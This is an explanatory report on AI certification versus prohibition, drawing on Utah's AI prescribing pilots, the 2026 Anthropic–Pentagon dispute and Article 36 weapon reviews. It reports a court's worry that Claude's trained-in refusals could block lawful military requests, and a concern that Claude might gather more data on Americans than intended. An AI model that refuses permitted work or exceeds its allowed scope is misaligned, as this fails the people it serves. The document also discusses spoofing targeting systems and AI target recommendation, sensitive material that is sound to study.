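# Can reliability certification replace outright bans on high-stakes uses of frontier AI models?

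## What do a prohibition and a reliability certificate each do?

Governments, professions and companies have two broad ways to control uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that could badly hurt someone if they went wrong. A categorical prohibition forbids a kind of use however well a particular system performs. Reliability certification permits a stated use because a system has met a performance standard in testing. Both are much older than AI. Airliners and pacemakers are certified before they reach the public, while an international treaty bans chemical weapons regardless of how they perform in tests.

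A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usable for many tasks that nobody specifically built or tested it for. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most earlier AI products did one job, such as flagging suspicious mammograms, and a regulator could test that job. A frontier model can draft a lease, fix software, discuss a rash and summarize battlefield reports, all for different customers. A certificate covers a stated use, but the same model remains available for thousands of others that nobody has tested.

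Some of those other uses are military. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that modern AI has an unusually small gap between civilian and military applications, so armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. Their list of military systems includes Defense Llama, which the company Scale AI adapted from Meta's general-purpose Llama model for work that includes targeting.

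### The same prescription in California and Utah

Suppose an AI looks at photographs of a patient's face, asks some questions and prescribes an acne cream.

California will soon bar clinics from using it that way. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1979 on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Medical Board of California (2026) summarized the bill as barring health care providers from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional. Prescribing is such a function, so on a plain reading the AI may not prescribe on its own, however accurate it is. It may still advise, but Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional keeps independent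 judgment when software informs the care.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which Utah allows Nolla Health's app to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults in the state. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

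According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot of this kind can apply to move away from advance approval only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to refuse or hand the patient to a person. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

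In Utah, the step from advance approval to issuing prescriptions alone works like a certificate. Someone sets a standard, and when the system meets it, a use that was prohibited becomes lawful for that system. Utah does not call any of this certification. Legally, the arrangement is a temporary waiver of a state rule, and the office says a waiver does not endorse or approve the product.

Certification also takes more work to run than a prohibition. To enforce California's rule, an inspector needs to establish that a clinic let an AI prescribe. Utah has to choose a numerical threshold, collect the data, check the company's figures and keep checking them. Mistakes also affect different patients. Too strict a prohibition leaves patients without care, which matters in a state where all but five counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, while patients certified systems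 treat are harmed if the state sets too lenient a standard.

### Who can impose them

Legislatures enact most prohibitions. California's law is one example, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists others in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Legislatures can also make certification possible. *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (ABC News, 2025) describes a US House bill under which an AI could qualify as a prescriber if the state concerned authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Countries can also prohibit things by treaty, as they have with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but these treaties bind only the countries that join.

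Regulators more often certify, within the powers a legislature has given them. The Utah office can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the profession also signs it. A waiver covers one company for a set period, and only the legislature or the agency, through rulemaking, can change the rule itself. A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review before launch. Certification is therefore harder to complete than prohibition, because several bodies may have to permit a use but any one with authority over it can block it.

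Buyers such as hospitals can also refuse to buy a kind of system, or can write acceptance tests into the contract. The Pentagon has standing rules of this sort for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Finally, developers set usage policies, the terms that customers accept to use a model. A usage policy can forbid something that no law forbids, and it can exempt a customer whose system has passed some test. But it applies only to that developer's customers, and the developer can change it. In 2026, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made it a practical question how much weight such terms should carry against a government's wishes.

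### Would the objection survive a system that never failed?

Prohibitions with the same wording can rest on different reasons. A conditional prohibition is a categorical prohibition meant to last only until a stated condition, such as adequate reliability, is met. An unconditional prohibition rests on reasons that would remain even if the system never failed. We can tell them apart by asking whether each objection to a use would still stand if the system did the task correctly every time, in every setting, by the objector's own standard.

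Nobody has a flawless AI system, but imagining one separates worries about error from other objections, which may be substantial. A flawless system would still carry out a bad order, so the worry about misuse remains, as does the view that a machine should not decide who dies.

Utah's exclusions are conditional. The office has so far kept controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, often because people misuse them), emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable out of every prescribing pilot. But it says that "nothing is excluded forever" and that riskier uses need stronger evidence, so a perfect system would be allowed. The office has not published how much evidence a system would need to prescribe opioids, which makes it hard for applicants to know whether they could get approval in practice.

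California's law is harder to classify. Its author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, gave several reasons for it in a press release from the union National Nurses United. One was patient safety, and a system that never failed would meet that concern. But Bonta also said that "technology should not replace human decision-making in health care." She may have meant this as a further point about safety, because humans catch mistakes. Or she may think patients are owed a human decision whether or not it is better, in which case no accuracy figure is relevant.

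The same ambiguity appears in a dispute in Utah over Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the board raised concerns about patient safety and argued that a renewal requires clinical reassessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, gave Tanner the example of a patient whose lab values have risen and whose dose may need adjusting. An AI that always caught this would satisfy anyone whose concern was the lab values, but not a board member who believed that reassessment by definition has to be done by a clinician.

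The test sorts the reasons for a prohibition into those that would still hold if the system were perfect and those that would not, and a single prohibition can have both. If even one reason would still hold and is enough to justify the prohibition by itself, the prohibition is unconditional. A certificate would then remove some of the reasons for the prohibition, but the prohibition would still be justified.

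### The four parts of a certificate

Any reliability certificate has four parts: approved conditions of use, a performance threshold, evidence that the system meets it, and a certifier.

The approved conditions of use are the task, users, environment and system version that the certificate covers. Nolla's conditions are narrow. The task is diagnosing and treating mild acne with creams and gels from a preapproved list. The users are adults in Utah, except those who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne or have certain other medical conditions. The environment is the company's own app, which takes in facial images and structured clinical data and cannot devise its own treatments. These conditions deliberately leave out much of what makes a frontier model useful, because a tester has less to check when a system can do fewer things.

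System version is the easiest condition to overlook. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into the AI's training. Even if these updates improve the system, the version renewing prescriptions in the tenth month may differ from the one physicians checked in the first.

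The performance threshold is the score that counts as good enough. Doctronic's proposal named its benchmarks, including the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but set no numbers for them. Utah's office now cites 95% agreement with physicians for prescribing pilots, but a physician and an AI can agree on the wrong drug. Harmless and dangerous disagreements also count equally against the score, which is presumably why the office also demands zero missed hard stops. There is no settled way to choose the threshold. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

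Certification requires evidence that the system meets the threshold on the approved task. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those are respectable figures for urgent care, but the company was asking to renew prescriptions, which can go wrong in different ways. The agreement therefore called for new evidence. Physicians would review every decision for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy, every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Statistical analysis is needed to determine whether a few hundred cases can rule out a rare but serious error.

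The certifier decides whether the evidence meets the threshold, and its independence matters as much as its competence. In Utah, companies may propose benchmarks but regulators must approve them, and the office has outside clinicians review each clinical proposal. The daily checking is less independent, because Nolla's chief medical advisor is also one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. To address this, the state verifies the key figures itself and has independent auditors examine the decision logs. A certifier must also be able to withdraw permission. Utah can end an agreement at any time, and a severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's returns the system to full physician review.

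### When use differs from the test

A certificate rests on the inference that a system that did well on the test cases will also do well on the cases it meets in use. The inference weakens when the two sets of cases differ, a difference called distribution shift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned to recognize vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. They also describe a subtler case, in which engineers train a weapon's AI on many landscapes but check it only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly adjusting the system to do well in those checks can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Failures on cases unlike those in training or testing are called out-of-distribution failures. Performance can drop sharply, sometimes because of a change that a person would think irrelevant, and the system may give no sign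 that it is failing.

Distribution shift can occur even between types of medication. Doctronic's AI could originally move on from advance physician review after 250 prescriptions in total. If most of those had been for blood pressure, regulators would have learned little about how it handled antidepressants. Utah's office has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. In November 2026, a year after the agreement began, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request.

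Approved conditions of use are the main defense, since they are meant to keep the system to cases like those in the test. This looks feasible for an acne app that takes photographs and fills in a form. It is much less clear that it's feasible for a frontier model that accepts any request in ordinary language, and even less clear in a war, where an enemy has strong reason to create untested conditions.

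Certification can replace a prohibition only if someone can show that a frontier model is reliable enough at the stated use, under the conditions in which it will be used, and if that reliability would answer the objection that led to the prohibition. When the objection is that the AI makes mistakes, the case for certification depends on the quality of the evidence, but even strong evidence of reliability does not answer the objection that a human ought to decide.

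## What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about in 2026?

Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. The two sides disagreed about those two uses and about whether a supplier should be able to prohibit them.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for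 military users was looser than the one for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed about.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, and Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. To keep its two restrictions, Anthropic now needed an exception to a rule that applied to all its competitors.

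Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 15 he told Michael that the proposed limits came from what Anthropic knew of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

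Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to a later declaration by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

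The Pentagon then sent new contract language, but Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei publicly refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security.

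At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day. In an internal memo, which The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He had just lost the customer to a rival, so his opinion is weak evidence about what the deal contained. But anyone who wants to replace a contractual prohibition with a technical safeguard needs evidence that the safeguard works.

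Negotiations with Anthropic continued for several days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

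### A conditional exclusion and an unconditional one

Amodei objected to using today's frontier systems to power fully autonomous weapons because, he wrote in his statement, they are "simply not reliable enough" and the guardrails such weapons would need do not exist yet. He did not object to autonomous weapons as such, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense." He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The exclusion is therefore a conditional prohibition, since neither reason would remain if Claude could identify targets without error and someone had built the guardrails.

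However, the condition was vague. Amodei's statement didn't specify an error rate or a test, or name an outside body that could decide when a system was ready. Utah at least gives its applicants a figure to meet. A general who wanted to use Claude in an autonomous weapon could only try to persuade Anthropic, which in effect both set the standard and decided whether a system met it.

Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon telephoned in real time. A military would understandably object to that arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But even if Michael's account is right, certification could solve the problem, because it settles what a system may do before an operation begins, so nobody has to call the vendor during it.

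Some of the procedures for this already existed. Before the Pentagon deployed a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud providers tested the model on prompts resembling real tasks and compared the answers with human ones. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations. Lin did not describe any that covered autonomous weapons.

Amodei defended the surveillance exclusion mainly by arguing that mass domestic surveillance with AI "is incompatible with democratic values." The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life. A more accurate system would produce a more accurate picture, which is worse from his point of view. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern in the emails, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.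 A perfect system would remove that concern but not the main objection, so the exclusion is unconditional.

Amodei added that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Congress could therefore settle this part of the dispute by changing the law on data purchases, but no test result could. The "any lawful use" clause treated both exclusions alike, although better engineering might one day have addressed the concern behind the other exclusion but not the concern about surveillance.

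### The case for the Pentagon

Pentagon officials answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress passes. The Pentagon argues that those laws should set the limits on what the military does, and that a software supplier should not add its own. This argument does not depend on whether Claude is reliable. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

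Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

This argument has considerable merit. Voters cannot remove Amodei, Anthropic can rewrite its usage policy at any time, and another developer might set different limits for worse reasons. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it was entitled to choose a different contractor.

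An AI system may be too unreliable for a use that is lawful. It could, for example, mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. An "any lawful use" clause takes the decision about whether a system is ready away from the vendor and leaves it to the Pentagon, which is supposed to rely on its evaluations and its directive on autonomous weapons. The disagreement about weapons was therefore largely about who should certify that a system is ready. On surveillance, the appeal to existing law answers the question of who decides, but not the objection that existing law permits too much.

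### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

The law at issue in San Francisco covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Lin struck down the designation made under that law, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. Once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that officials had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which would make little sense if they believed the company was a saboteur.

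The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly and covers manipulation by "any person." On September 25, a federal appeals panel in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

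The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term, according to passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the designation.

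The judges' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model, while Katsas stressed that whatever Anthropic trained into the model beforehand stays there. How much this matters depends on how often Claude refuses military requests, and the evidence Lin reviewed on that was thin. Government lawyers in Lin's court repeatedly cited a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

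At the May hearing, two judges also treated Claude's unreliability as a point against Anthropic. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But if unpredictability is a reason to exclude a supplier, it is also a reason to exclude the suppliers of the models that replaced Claude.

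On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

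The litigation concerns how far the government may go in penalizing a supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

### What the June memorandum requires

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a policy for all national security uses of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under it, agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that its operation complies with law and government policy.

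The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Robustness is an ambitious requirement, because most certificates cover only approved conditions. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. All four properties concern how well a system does what its operators want, so a system for watching an entire population could have all of them.

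The standard does not include all four parts of a certificate. It has no performance threshold, and the phrase "given conditions" does not specify the approved conditions of use, so someone else must define them. Trump told defense and intelligence officials to submit standardized testing methods within 120 days, by October 3. The agencies that want to use the systems are also largely responsible for assuring them, so the certifier is not independent of the buyer.

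Another clause, which plainly bears on the Anthropic dispute, requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Lin found that Anthropic already had no technical means of doing any of this to a deployed model. It is less clear whether "prevent use" also covers a contract term that forbids a use, or a refusal that the developer trained into the model before delivery.

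That ambiguity matters for certification because a refusal can be a safety feature. Utah requires Nolla's acne app to stop when a patient is pregnant. A military system might need to stop when it encounters conditions that nobody has tested. NSPM-11 does not obviously rule out stops that the government chooses or approves, but it leaves little room for a vendor to insist on stops of its own.

Vendors also have a financial reason to comply. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that agency heads are to terminate contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year each.

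On surveillance, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities. This does not meet Amodei's objection, which was to surveillance that the law allows.

### Did the 2024 prohibitions survive?

Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance." The memorandum's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, prohibited some uses of AI and required testing and oversight for other high-impact uses.

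NSPM-11 does not mention the framework by name, but the "associated guidance" it rescinded probably includes the framework, since Biden's officials wrote it to carry out the memorandum that Trump rescinded. Trump also ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, due by September 3, which would serve the same purpose as the framework. That policy, or a classified annex due on the same date, could contain prohibitions.

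The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also barred them, with narrow exceptions, from using AI to infer a person's emotional state, and required them to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Better test results would not obviously answer the objections behind these rules, although the emotion rule surely rested partly on doubts about whether AI can read emotions at all.

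At least one entry on the 2024 list was conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, which is close to reliability certification. Replacing this entry with a general duty of assurance loses little, as long as the agency actually does the testing and keeps trained people in charge.

Some of the rest survives in other forms. Several of the 2024 prohibitions covered only conduct that was already unlawful and remains so. NSPM-11 itself prohibits using AI to censor free speech and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The nuclear commitment is older than the framework and appears in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The clearest losses are the prohibitions that went further than the law, such as the one on inferring emotions, and the list itself, which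 gave officials something definite to check projects against. The privacy advocacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

On this reading, assurance did replace a set of prohibitions in 2026, but in an odd order. Trump removed the prohibitions first and gave officials four months to propose how to test the systems. In Utah, by contrast, an AI has to pass testing before it may prescribe without advance approval.

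## What does a legal review of a new weapon establish?

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on what the military does with AI. For a new weapon, an armed force's lawyers should identify those limits through a legal review, which determines whether international law allows the weapon's use before it enters service. A weapon has to pass this review, much as an AI system has to pass certification, but reviewers assess whether the weapon is lawful and consider its reliability only where the law makes it relevant.

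### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires states that have joined the treaty to review new weapons. More than 170 have joined. When one of them studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

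Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a state must begin its legal review when it first studies a weapon. A light review is enough at that stage, but it must become more thorough once development begins. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another country's findings. A government buying an AI targeting system would therefore need enough access to the developer's test results to judge them for itself.

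Article 36 also covers new "means" and "methods" of warfare. A means is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a way of fighting, such as attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones. Each state chooses its own reviewers. Some states have standing committees, but a single official can also conduct the review, as can a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system, because a reviewer has to understand how the developers trained and tested the system and will usually need help from technical experts.

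The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton 2026, *Winning by the Rules*), and a Pentagon directive now requires these reviews. Another directive, 3000.09, adds a separate policy review for autonomous weapons. The US government denies that Article 36 reflects customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan finds the question difficult but argues that every state's duty to ensure respect for the laws of war requires at least some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

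### The steps of a review

Once reviewers have established that Article 36 applies, they look for a specific ban on the weapon. A laser designed to cause permanent blindness fails at this step in any state that has joined the 1995 protocol against such weapons. Better test results would not help, because the protocol bans these lasers regardless of how accurate they are.

If no specific ban applies, reviewers turn to general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than any military purpose requires. Another forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a particular military target or limit their effects. A standard example is the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London in the Second World War and could hardly aim at anything smaller than a city. A modern missile with the same warhead could pass, because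 it can hit a chosen building. For an inaccurate weapon, the rule works much like a conditional prohibition, since better guidance can remove the objection.

Reviewers judge the weapon's normal or expected use and set aside possible misuse. Otherwise every rifle would fail, since a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. This standard is awkward to apply to a frontier model, which has no single normal use. A reviewer would have to review the model for a particular task, such as finding armored vehicles in drone video.

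Compliance with several of the most important rules depends on the circumstances of each attack. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. A reviewer cannot know in advance whether a particular attack will comply, but can ask whether the weapon makes compliance harder and, if it does, attach conditions to the approval.

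Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in conditions where it is accurate enough. A reviewer can also limit what a weapon may attack. For example, no general rule bans incendiary weapons, but Buchan thinks a reviewer should allow an autonomous one to attack only structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them.

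The vehicle's checklist closely resembles a certificate's approved conditions of use. Armed forces can write such conditions into their rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures.

### Why a review cannot replace a prohibition

A reviewer applies existing prohibitions. If no rule forbids a kind of weapon, the reviewer has no legal ground for rejecting it, even if people strongly object to it for other reasons. Buchan notes that Article 36 does not require an ethical review or a policy review of when a state should use the weapon.

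An unmodified weapon that has passed review can fail a later one if the law changes. Buchan says that a state must repeat the review when its legal obligations change, and some states try to anticipate such changes to avoid spending money on a weapon that a treaty may soon ban. A legal review therefore cannot replace a ban on a weapon, because every weapon would pass if states abolished all prohibitions.

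Reviewers can consider objections unrelated to error if those objections have a basis in law. Buchan says that if an AI system is expected to be used for mass surveillance, the reviewer must consider the right to privacy under human rights law, and might tell commanders to limit the scope, length and intensity of the surveillance.

The Martens Clause, an old provision, might let reviewers go further. Under it, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Some lawyers read this as a rule in its own right. A reviewer who agreed could reject even an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake, on the ground that a machine should not decide to kill. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading, and he treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules. The US delegation told a 2015 meeting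 on autonomous weapons that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. If Buchan and the delegation are right, people who object to machines deciding to kill need to persuade governments to make that objection law before any reviewer can act on it.

### Reviewing a weapon that contains machine learning

Machine learning makes it harder to predict what a weapon will do. A weapon may do very well in tests even though its developers cannot explain why, and Buchan warns that its compliance with the law then "may be more luck than judgement." Its training data may leave out places where it will operate. If it keeps learning in service, it may acquire behavior that nobody tested. An enemy may also disguise a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

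Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer on these points. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict the system to defensive use, to stable and predictable environments, or to constant direct human control. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the armed force cannot deploy the system. So a review can result in something like a ban on that one system until the evidence improves.

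Neither Article 36 nor the rules that reviewers apply set a maximum error rate. Suppose Buchan's vehicle, in good weather, mistakes one civilian in a thousand for a combatant. One state might approve it because its own soldiers do worse, while another might reject it because the mistakes are foreseeable. There is no agreement on which state is right, or on whether soldiers are the proper comparison.

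**Retraining**

An armed force will often want to change a system soon after approving it. Wood and Hamilton point out that models benefit from retraining on fresh data from the theater of war. But testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one, so reviewers may still be examining one version when soldiers ask for its successor.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, which raises the question of whether a retrained model counts as new. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service lives. Buchan thinks this goes further than the article requires, and would ask for a new review only after a material change. By his standard, cyber-defense software modified to attack enemy networks needs a new review, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

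Retraining is harder to classify than either of his examples. Wood and Hamilton note that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a large model's behavior significantly, in ways that are hard to interpret. Engineers may have to test the new version to tell whether a change is material, and that testing is much of the work a new review would require.

Wood and Hamilton propose running the legal review alongside development instead of leaving it to the end. The US and other NATO militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to give advice on request. A problem is cheaper to fix at the design stage than after engineers have built several versions on top of it. The advisers would also learn how a system behaves as it develops, which should help reviewers who would otherwise see only the finished product and test results.

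The proposal is a sensible way to save time, and it is not presented as a complete solution. It explicitly adds no oversight, which will appeal to companies but limits what it can achieve. A company could ignore the advice. The advisers might also become reluctant to criticize a design they had helped shape, so someone else would need to make the final decision. A faster review would still need a standard for deciding when a system is reliable enough.

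**Software that recommends targets**

Many military AI systems do not fire weapons. Buchan discusses three that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts and officers then decide whether to attack.

Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare that need a review, because they contribute directly to targeting. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not need one. In his view, reviewers of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, since the system is designed to find people at home, and should require a careful assessment before each strike.

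The US, however, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. Software therefore falls within its reviews only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan puts Israel's Iron Dome air defense in that category because it runs without interruption from spotting a missile to intercepting it. A frontier model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an analyst is much less directly connected to a weapon. It could influence many strikes without undergoing a US weapons review, although other Pentagon evaluations might cover it.

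### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

Fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan quotes. Others may conduct reviews without disclosing them, but he concludes that many of the Protocol's 170-odd members probably do not meet their obligation.

States that conduct reviews mostly keep them secret for national security reasons. Buchan reports that this secrecy has led to doubts about how rigorous the reviews are and whether some states do them at all. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 creates no outside body to check the result. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and Australia has published a guide to its own, but neither step would let an outsider check the verdict on a particular weapon.

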